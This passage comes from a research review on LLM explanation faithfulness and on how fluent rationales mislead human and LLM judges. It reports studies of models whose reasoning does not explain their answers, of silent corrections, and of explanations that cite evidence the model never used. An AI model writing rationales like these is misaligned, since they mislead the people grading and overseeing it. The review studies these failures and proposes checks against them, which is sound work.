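- The original reasoning and answer are consistent with each other.
- The new reasoning and answer are consistent with each other and with the planted argument, unless the model explicitly identifies what was wrong before changing course.
- The conclusion of the reasoning, or the answer, differs from the original.

Suppose a model originally concludes that North had more revenue. The planted text gives South's February revenue as 50 instead of 20, which puts South ahead by 80 to 75. The model might continue in any of these ways:

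| Continuation | Final answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the figure and concludes that South is ahead | South | Pass |
| Accepts the figure and concludes that South is ahead | North | Fail: the answer contradicts the reasoning |
| Uses the correct figure without comment | North | Fail: the change is unexplained |
| Points out the wrong figure and corrects it | North | Fail: the conclusion is the same as before |

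The second failure in this table, a silent correction, leaves the reader with reasoning that doesn't explain the answer. The third, an open correction, is what a careful analyst would do, but it fails under the published formula because neither the conclusion nor the answer has changed.

These are the pass rates for five of the models:

| Model | Table problems | All problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 89.8% | 73.3% |
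| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 82.5% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.1% | 42.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 34.2% | 27.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 22.6% | 32.1% |

The average over all 12 models was 57.9% on table problems, compared with 28.1% on mathematics and 24.2% on code. Han and colleagues suggest that a model has to fix an error in mathematics or code before it can finish, which encourages silent corrections. A claim about a table leaves more room to argue either way.

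A response can pass only if the planted argument changes something, so Qwen3-32B's 89.8% pass rate also means that the model was very easy to lead into error. A low rate could come from a model that ignores its own reasoning or from one that is good at catching mistakes. Han and colleagues found that most failures came from inconsistency after the planted argument, not from a lack of any change, so open corrections are probably not the main reason for the low scores. Publishing the rate of open corrections separately would show whether this is right.

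The study's comparisons within model families are easier to interpret. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model mainly for correct answers, lowered the overall pass rate of versions already trained on worked examples from 60.1% to 46.3% for MiMo-7B and from 61.4% to 50.9% for Olmo-3-7B. Accuracy can't replace the test either, since Han and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.09 between accuracy and the pass rate, not statistically significant, after allowing for differences between models and tasks.

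An o3 judge identified the conclusions of the reasoning and answers, and its labels closely matched human labels. The bigger uncertainty is whether a model treats text from another model as its own. All 12 models are open because companies generally prevent users from editing a closed model's reasoning. The results may therefore not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

### From mismatched rationales to edited instructions

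Zhang and colleagues ran three tests on TimeOmni-o1, which provide evidence of faithfulness ranging from weak to strong. The system combines a 9-billion-parameter language model with a separate forecasting model. For a question, the language model writes a rationale and the answer. For a forecast, it writes a rationale ending in an instruction, such as to expect solar output to stay well below its usual peak. The forecasting model then produces the numbers from the series and the language model's internal representation of the text.

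In the first test, GPT-5.4 scored from 1 to 5 how well each rationale supported the system's output. It then scored mismatched pairs, in which the rationale came from one example and the output from another.

| Task | Matched | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 4.72 | 1.45 |
| Forecasting | 3.26 | 2.53 |

The comparison rules out generic rationales that would suit any example. But a rationale written to justify an answer already chosen would also fit that answer better than a random one. The mismatched pairs are also easy to spot, since one may combine a rationale about heart signals with a question about electricity use. The gap was much smaller for forecasts, which shows that the rationale and the numbers often agreed only loosely.

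In the second test, Zhang and colleagues compared the support scores for right and wrong answers. They reasoned that if the system wrote its rationales to fit its answers, they would support wrong answers as strongly as right ones. The scores averaged 4.90 for right answers and 4.43 for wrong ones.

This difference has other explanations. Wrong answers are harder to justify even after the fact, because the data don't support them. The judge also had a reference rationale while scoring, so it could often detect wrong answers and may have given their rationales lower scores for that reason. Its instructions were to ignore correctness, but there is no check that it did.

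In the third test, an intervention, Zhang and colleagues replaced the sentence in the forecast instruction that describes the size of the peak with five alternatives, from a small fraction of the usual high to well above it, and changed nothing else. If the forecasting model used the instruction, the predicted peak should rise with the stated one. The rank correlation between stated and predicted peaks averaged 0.74, where chance would give 0. In 97.0% of examples, the highest stated peak produced a higher prediction than the lowest, where chance would give 50%.

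This is good evidence that the forecast depended on that sentence, but it doesn't cover everything in the rationale. The researchers edited the instructions that Claude had written for the dataset, not the system's own, and changed only the statement about size. If a rationale gave three reasons for a low peak, the forecast could follow the word "low" without depending on any of them. The test also doesn't apply to questions, where the language model produces the answer itself.

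In one of the paper's examples, solar output in part of Germany had peaked at about 2,500 to 2,700 megawatts on three successive days, and the weather report for the fourth mentioned clouds and late showers. TimeOmni-o1 predicted a peak of 1,144 megawatts, close to the actual 1,090. When the researchers replaced the report with an uninformative placeholder, the prediction rose to 2,414, so the report clearly affected the forecast. But a version trained without rationales also lowered its peak, to 820 megawatts, which shows that the system didn't need written reasoning to take account of the weather.

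### Predicting the answer from the explanation

Forward simulation tests an explanation by having a judge use it to predict the model's answer, without seeing that answer. If the judge can do this reliably, the explanation conveys something about the model's behaviour.

*Interpretable LLM-based Table Question Answering* (2024) applies this test to a system called Plan-of-SQLs, which breaks a question into small steps, translates each one into a database command and runs it. Its explanation shows the intermediate results, so a judge can see how each step narrows the table to the relevant rows. Judges predicted the system's answers better from these explanations than from those of the other methods tested. Human and LLM judges agreed with each other up to 90.59% of the time, but this doesn't show how often their predictions were right.

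In a system like Plan-of-SQLs, the answer depends on the displayed steps because running them produces it, though the steps don't show why the model chose them. When the rationale is written in prose, the answer may not depend on it, and Zhou and colleagues argue that much of the work on explaining answers about tables produces justifications after the fact.

Forward simulation has a serious weakness when the judge predicts the answer to the same question the explanation is about. An explanation that ends with "so North had 75 and South had 50" reveals the answer, so the judge would succeed even if the model had picked North because it was in the first row. The test then measures only conclusion consistency.

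In a stronger version, the judge predicts the answer after a change to the data. For example, if South's units sold for 10 each, South would lead on revenue but North would still lead on units.

| Stated method | Predicted answer on the changed table | What it means if the model answers "North" |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up revenue | South | The rationale failed to predict the model's behaviour |
| Comparing units | North | The rationale predicted the model's behaviour |

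If the model really compares units, the unsound rationale about units should pass this test and the sound one about revenue should fail it. But a model that always picks the first row would also answer "North", so the tester would have to swap the rows too. The model may also use a different method on the changed table, for example because the new prices draw attention to the revenue column.

### Explanations that predict the effect of changes

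Some explanations help predict what happens when records change. In *ReSS*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict outcomes such as diabetes, Alzheimer's disease and loan default. They first trained a decision tree, which makes predictions through a series of yes/no tests, such as whether a patient is older than 26.5. For each record the tree classified correctly, GPT-4.1 turned the tests into a written explanation. The Qwen model then learned to write such explanations before predicting an outcome.

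Yi and colleagues tested whether the model's predictions depended on the features named in its rationales. They replaced the values of one to four features with "unknown" and had the model try again, testing mentioned and unmentioned features separately. On all five datasets, hiding mentioned features lowered accuracy sharply, and more so with each additional feature, while hiding unmentioned features made little difference. A reader of the original rationale could therefore have predicted which changes would matter.

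This is more direct evidence about the model's explanations than STaDS provides, because the features came from the rationale for each prediction rather than from a general ranking. On the diabetes data, the model was also more accurate (85.7%) than the decision tree (76.6%) and XGBoost (78.8%), a widely used method for tabular data.

The training may have made the contrast larger. To create extra examples, Yi and colleagues sometimes replaced the values of features that were not in the tree's reasoning with "unknown", but never those of features that were. The model was therefore trained on "unknown" in the features it was likely to leave out of a rationale. In a feature it usually mentioned, the value was unfamiliar and could have disrupted the prediction for that reason alone. Replacing the values with other realistic ones would be a better test. The mentioned features are also the most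 informative ones, so hiding them would reduce the accuracy of almost any accurate model, whatever its rationale contained.

A comparison within the study partly answers the last objection. Yi and colleagues trained another version on explanations that GPT-4.1 wrote from the record and the correct label, without the decision tree. Those explanations could discuss every feature in the record, useful or not. Hiding the features that this version mentioned hurt its performance much less. The two versions' rationales therefore differed in how well they identified the data that mattered, even though both versions started from the same base model and were trained on explanations written by GPT-4.1.

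## Do expert-sounding explanations mislead evaluators?

A convincing explanation can lead an evaluator into two mistakes. The first is accepting a wrong answer. If a model answers the revenue question with "South" and adds two fluent paragraphs about seasonal demand, a grader who doesn't add up the revenue cells might mark it correct. The second is treating a good explanation as proof of knowledge. If a model correctly explains that unit sales can't rank regions by revenue unless prices are equal, a grader may wrongly assume that it will use the revenue column on the next table.

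Researchers have found evidence of both mistakes, mostly with general-knowledge, mathematics and literary questions. Of the studies below, only the one on explaining predictions from records uses structured data.

### How people judge answers they can't check

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) recruited 301 adults in the United States, most of whom had no special knowledge of the subjects tested. Each participant saw 40 questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, an older Google model, answered multiple-choice questions ranging from school to professional level, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

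The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which participants never saw. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. For trivia questions, it was the probability the model assigned to "true" when asked whether its own answer was true or false.

They first looked at calibration, or how closely confidence matches accuracy. If people give a group of answers an average probability of 90% and only 60% are right, they are off by 30 points. The expected calibration error averages these gaps across groups of answers with similar confidence. People's error was larger than the model's for all three models, and was about 29 points in the GPT-3.5 experiments. On the multiple-choice questions, people's error came mainly from overestimating the models' accuracy.

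They also measured discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, using the area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random ratings would give 0.5.

| Model | AUC of the model's internal confidence | AUC of people who read its explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
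| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The results for discrimination are more convincing than those for calibration. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that covered all levels of model confidence, so participants saw more low-confidence answers than a random sample would contain. People who knew roughly how accurate the models usually were would have overestimated their accuracy on these questions. This selection may explain part of the calibration error, but not why people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

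In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and the certainty they expressed. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The briefest responses had a median of 9 words and gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Participants were least confident in answers with no explanation, more confident in those with a short one, and most confident in those with a long one. But the AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for no explanation, so the extra text didn't help people identify the right answers.

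Participants also trusted an answer more if the model wrote that it was sure. Steyvers and colleagues had assigned these expressions of confidence without regard to whether the answer was right, so they were no better a guide to correctness than length was. When the researchers kept only the ratings for which the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, both calibration and discrimination improved. Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because they had little knowledge to use when they doubted the model. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

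The study's participants had little except the explanation to go on, whereas an analyst checking a database query can run it or add up a column by hand. The study therefore doesn't show how often an analyst would approve a faulty query, although one who only skims the explanation may not do much better than the participants.

### LLM judges that see the reasoning

A judge with knowledge of the subject might use a rationale to find mistakes instead of being persuaded by it. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested this with ten LLM judges. The judges had no reference answers and replied "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" if not. They graded each answer twice, once without the model's reasoning and once with it.

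Qwen3-8B correctly answered 23.2% of 500 general-knowledge questions. When the same model judged its own answers, it accepted 57.8% without seeing the reasoning and 88.0% after seeing it. The table, calculated from the published results, shows the share of *wrong* answers by Qwen3-8B and the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1 that four of the judges accepted.

| Judge | Qwen3-8B's wrong answers, without reasoning | With reasoning | DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers, without reasoning | With reasoning |
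|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 23% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 17% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 18% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 12% | 63% |

The stronger judges performed largely as hoped on Qwen3-8B's answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted far fewer wrong answers when it could read the reasoning, but it also rejected too many correct ones, 44% compared with 9% without the reasoning.

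DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning misled every judge in the table, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 itself. Tu and colleagues suggest that its reasoning looks plausible and well structured even when the answer is wrong. Alternatively, Qwen3-8B may express more doubt. In one of their examples, it writes "Maybe" and notes that some sources say Toyota came to the United States in 1957, the correct year, before settling on 1958. Strong judges may have responded to such hesitation instead of checking the facts, much as Steyvers and colleagues' participants did. Either way, a judge that performs well on a weak model's rationales may fail on a strong model's, so researchers should test a judge on rationales from the models it will grade.

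The effect also appeared in mathematics, where a judge could in principle check the work. Given 70 right and 70 wrong answers to competition problems, Qwen3-8B accepted 37 of the wrong answers without the reasoning and 59 with it. GPT-4o accepted one wrong answer without the reasoning and six with it.

To find out what the judges were reacting to, Tu and colleagues added four true but irrelevant sentences to the start of Qwen3-8B's reasoning, including one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. The answers stayed the same, and 44.8% of them were correct.

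| Judge | Pass rate with original reasoning | Irrelevant sentences at the start | Irrelevant sentences at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0% | 61.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 48.6% | 18.4% | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% |

An irrelevant opening doesn't justify rejecting almost every answer when nearly half are right, although a judge might reasonably take it as a sign that something has gone wrong. Relevance sometimes mattered more than truth. When the researchers made the inserted opening sentences false, GPT-4o's pass rate rose slightly, from 18.4% to 23.4%, while Qwen3-8B's fell to 47.6%.

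These judges gave verdicts without writing out their own reasoning, and they had no documents to consult. A judge that has the table and checks each claim against it should be harder to mislead. The risk is greater when the judge sees only the question and the response, as in some of the rubric studies above.

### Missing steps and wrong reasons

A rationale can also persuade by leaving things out. The rationale that compares units never establishes that prices were equal, and a judge that fills in this step may not notice that the model skipped it.

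Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, measured how well judges notice such gaps. They took 450 mathematics solutions in which people had labelled every step correct, and removed 10% to 70% of the middle steps. At 70%, a typical 13-step solution lost six steps. Three judges then scored completeness from 0 to 4. For comparison, GPT-4.1 produced reference scores using the full solution and a list of the missing steps.

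| Middle steps removed | Reference score | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.47 | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.75 |
| 30% | 3.06 | 3.74 | 3.86 | 3.63 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 3.39 | 3.67 | 3.26 |
| 70% | 2.17 | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 |

Even the most heavily cut solutions got about 3 out of 4. The reference scores come from a model, not from people, so the exact size of the error is uncertain. A skilled reader might also consider some of the missing steps too obvious to write out. But comparing GPT-4.1's own scores depends less on whether its standard is right. With 70% of the middle steps missing, it gave an average score of 2.17 when its input showed what was missing and 2.95 when it had to find the gaps itself.

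The judges were better at recognising a step that didn't follow, at least when they knew which step to check. Mittal and Arike replaced one step in each solution with a plausible but invalid one. Judges assessing only that step rejected it 82.7% to 94.7% of the time. Judges searching the whole solution located the exact step only 55.8% to 68.0% of the time, and reported errors in 40.4% to 54.9% of the intact solutions. The invalid steps that o4-mini accepted contained fewer mathematical symbols than the ones it caught. This may mean errors are harder to spot in prose than in formulas, which would be a problem for rationales written as commentary.

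A more direct test is to show a judge a correct answer with a wrong explanation. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models write such responses to questions from five benchmarks on general reasoning, medicine, finance and professional work. Their example is that 2 + 2 is 4 "because adding two and two gives five". In a separate query, the same model had to say whether the answer was right but the reasoning incorrect or misleading. The models did the same with correct answers whose explanations were incomplete.

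| What the model tried to write | How often it later agreed that it had done so |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, correct explanation | 83% |
| Correct answer, wrong explanation | 79% |
| Correct answer, incomplete explanation | 46% |

Scores for wrong explanations ranged from 47% for GPT-5 to 100% for GPT-4o, with 67% for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures don't measure how well the models detect errors. The explanations had no outside check, so a model that disagrees with itself may have missed a flaw or failed to write a flawed explanation. The expected reply was also always "yes", so GPT-4o's perfect score could reflect a habit of agreeing, as Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge.

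The low figure for incomplete explanations is harder to attribute to such a habit, because the habit would have raised it. Either the models couldn't write incomplete explanations on purpose, or they didn't recognise them afterwards. The second possibility would fit the results of C2-Faith, where judges gave high marks to solutions with large gaps.

### Explaining predictions from records

Training on tabular data can encourage explanations that sound better supported than they are. In *TLRD*, Liang, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained small models to explain predictions such as whether a borrower will default. A larger teacher model received each training record with its correct label, statistics for the whole dataset and 16 similar cases, and had to explain why the label was plausible. The small student model then learned to write similar explanations before giving a prediction, but it received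 only the record.

In one published example, the student model, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, correctly predicts that an applicant will default. Its explanation reads like a credit analyst's report, with sections on the applicant, statistics and similar cases. According to the explanation, a certain document flag appears in 77.8% of defaults and 70.4% of other loans, and "similar default records" share several of the applicant's attributes. But the model had no statistics or other records to consult. The percentages may be right, since the model could have learned them in training, and Liang and colleagues treat the pattern as supported by the dataset. The comparison with similar records, however, doesn't describe anything the model did when it made this prediction.

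A reader who has only the applicant's record can't check either claim, and the professional format doesn't show whether a prediction is right. On the loan data, this model had an F1 score of 25.7%. Precision and recall can't both be higher than the F1 score, so either at least about three-quarters of its predicted defaults were wrong or it missed at least about three-quarters of the real ones. The task is hard, and XGBoost, the standard method for tabular data, reached only 29.8%. The model was trained to write a full three-part explanation for every prediction, right or wrong.

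Liang and colleagues warn that the teacher may produce "plausible but unsupported justifications", which the student then learns to imitate. They used automatic checks and a small human study to assess whether the explanations were grounded, consistent and useful, and say a larger study with experts in each subject is needed.

Ratings in human studies like this depend on what the raters are asked and what they can see. A loan officer may find an explanation readable and useful because it highlights three features and states a clear conclusion, but the officer can't tell whether the 77.8% is correct without checking it against the dataset. Studies should therefore report ratings of readability and usefulness separately from checks of factual grounding.

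### Does a good explanation show that the model understands?

In the cases so far, evaluators believed something false or unsupported, but an entirely correct explanation can also mislead them about what the model can do.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that an exam can test people's understanding of a concept with only a few of the possible questions because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, rather than 5, 7 and 5, will define it wrongly and write faulty haikus too. A small set of well-chosen questions, which the researchers call a keystone, can therefore rule out all the usual misunderstandings.

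The researchers treat an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels each possible example or statement as valid or invalid, and call the correct interpretation *f*\*. A set of questions *S* is a keystone if the only human interpretation that agrees with *f*\* on all of *S* is *f*\* itself. A language model, unlike a person, may agree with *f*\* on all of *S* but differ elsewhere, which the researchers call "potemkin understanding". They conclude that exams designed for people are valid for language models only if the models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people.

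That condition is stricter than necessary. A model might treat haikus as having three lines of nine syllables, a mistake no person is likely to make, and asking for a definition would still expose it. An exam fails only if a model's misunderstanding produces right answers on the exam and wrong answers elsewhere. Experiments can test whether this happens.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested this with 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, first defined each concept and got 94.2% of the definitions right. The models then had to apply the concepts they had defined correctly.

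| Task | Published "potemkin rate" | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example of the concept | 0.55 | About 27.5% |
| Write an example that meets certain constraints | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The published rate for the first task is double the models' actual error rate. Random guessing would get half of those questions wrong, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make a score of 1 equal to guessing. The published rate is more than half, but the models were wrong on only a little over a quarter of the questions.

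In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and recognised this when asked. The equivalent with tables would be a model that correctly defines revenue, ranks regions by units, and then agrees that units aren't revenue.

One objection to reading these results as evidence of a non-human kind of misunderstanding is that people can also recite a definition without being able to use it. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that one definition may be too weak a test. When they also required correct answers to some classification questions, the models did only modestly better on further questions.

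The tasks may also be hard for people who understand the concepts. The researchers reply with examples of errors that they think no such person would make. Scores from people on the same tasks would be stronger evidence.

A model can also fail to apply a concept it understands. It processes text as tokens rather than sounds, so it may have trouble producing a rhyme even if it understands what one is. GPT-4o recognized its own bad rhyme, which fits this explanation at least as well as it fits a misunderstanding of rhyming.

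These objections weaken the claim about how models misunderstand, but a correct definition still gave evaluators only weak evidence of what a model could do, because models often failed to apply the concepts they had correctly defined.

It is less clear how far this holds for newer models. Mancoridis and colleagues also had models write an example or a non-example of a concept, then later asked them which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, compared with about 2% for two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. But DeepSeek-R1 still got 52% of the editing tasks wrong, so a model can be self-consistent and still misapply concepts.

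The 2026 study by Mancoridis and Hitzig includes a similar test on newer models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. On average, the ten models agreed with their own valid examples 94% of the time and with their own invalid ones 83% of the time. The study has no correctness labels for the examples, so it doesn't show whether the gap between defining and applying concepts has narrowed. It does give another reason not to treat consistency as understanding, because on medical questions the more self-consistent models also tended to repeat more of the mistakes that clinicians had identified in AI advice. Within a single model, though, consistency on a topic didn't predict mistakes on that topic.

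### Making evaluators harder to persuade

The simplest remedy is to hide the reasoning while grading the answer. Tu and colleagues found that this raised the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.5's verdicts on DeepSeek-V3.1's general-knowledge answers from 55.8% to 90.0%. For Qwen3-8B's answers, however, it lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 84.0% to 75.8%.

Hiding the reasoning also appeared to make judging less accurate on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Qwen3-8B judged its own answers correctly 75.2% of the time without the reasoning and 94.6% with it. But 94.0% of the answers were correct, so a judge that passed every answer would have done almost as well. With the reasoning visible, Qwen3-8B passed 99.0% of them.

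Most benchmarks for structured data avoid this trade-off because they have reference answers, so a grader can mark the answer without seeing the rationale. A separate grader can then assess the reasoning without knowing whether the answer was correct, so that a correct answer doesn't make weak reasoning look better. Hiding the rationale can't help this second grader, who has to read it, and missing steps and fluent wording cause the most harm at this stage.

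For that task, a benchmark can require the model to cite a cell for every figure it takes from the table. Here is what a grader would see for three rationales about the revenue question:

| Rationale | Cells cited | What a check of the cells would show |
|---|---|---|
| Two paragraphs on seasonal demand, concluding that South is ahead | None | Nothing in the table supports the conclusion |
| North's January revenue was 42, so North is ahead | North, January, revenue | The cell contains 40 |
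| North sold 15 units and South 10, so North is ahead | Four unit cells | All the figures are correct, but the revenue column is missing |

A program can confirm the first two findings, however well the rationale is written. In the third case, as with MERIT, someone still has to decide which cells were necessary. Citations therefore give graders specific claims to check rather than an impression of expertise. Requiring them would also expose explanations like the one about similar loan records, because the model would have no records to cite.

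ViTaB-A showed that a model can answer correctly and still cite the wrong cells. A long list of citations may also make a rationale look more credible to a grader who doesn't open them. Checking the citations has to be automatic or compulsory to be of much use. None of the persuasion studies above tested whether citations make graders more accurate.

Neither remedy shows whether a model can use a method that it explains well. The best way to find out is to ask the model to apply the method to a new table where the likely shortcuts fail. Mancoridis and colleagues similarly tested whether models could apply concepts they had explained. For example, after a model explains how to compare revenue between regions, an evaluator could ask it which theatre earned the most from ticket sales.

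| Theatre | Tickets sold | Takings |
|---|---|---|
| Albion | 120 | 600 |
| Regent | 90 | 810 |
| Crown | 100 | 500 |

A model that compares takings will answer "Regent", while one that compares quantities or picks the first row will answer "Albion". Because the wording changes, the model also has to recognise that takings are revenue. A model that guesses at random has a one-in-three chance of getting this table right, but only a one-in-243 chance of getting five such tables right. A program can generate the tables and mark the answers, so the score doesn't depend on whether an explanation is persuasive.

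The main limitation is that success on one kind of table may not carry over to another, so the new tables should vary in more than their numbers. Some could have missing values, others could give a price and a quantity instead of a total, and others could require the model to link two tables. A few wrong answers might be arithmetic slips, but a model that repeatedly picks the theatre with the most tickets hasn't learned to compare revenue, even if it can explain the idea well.
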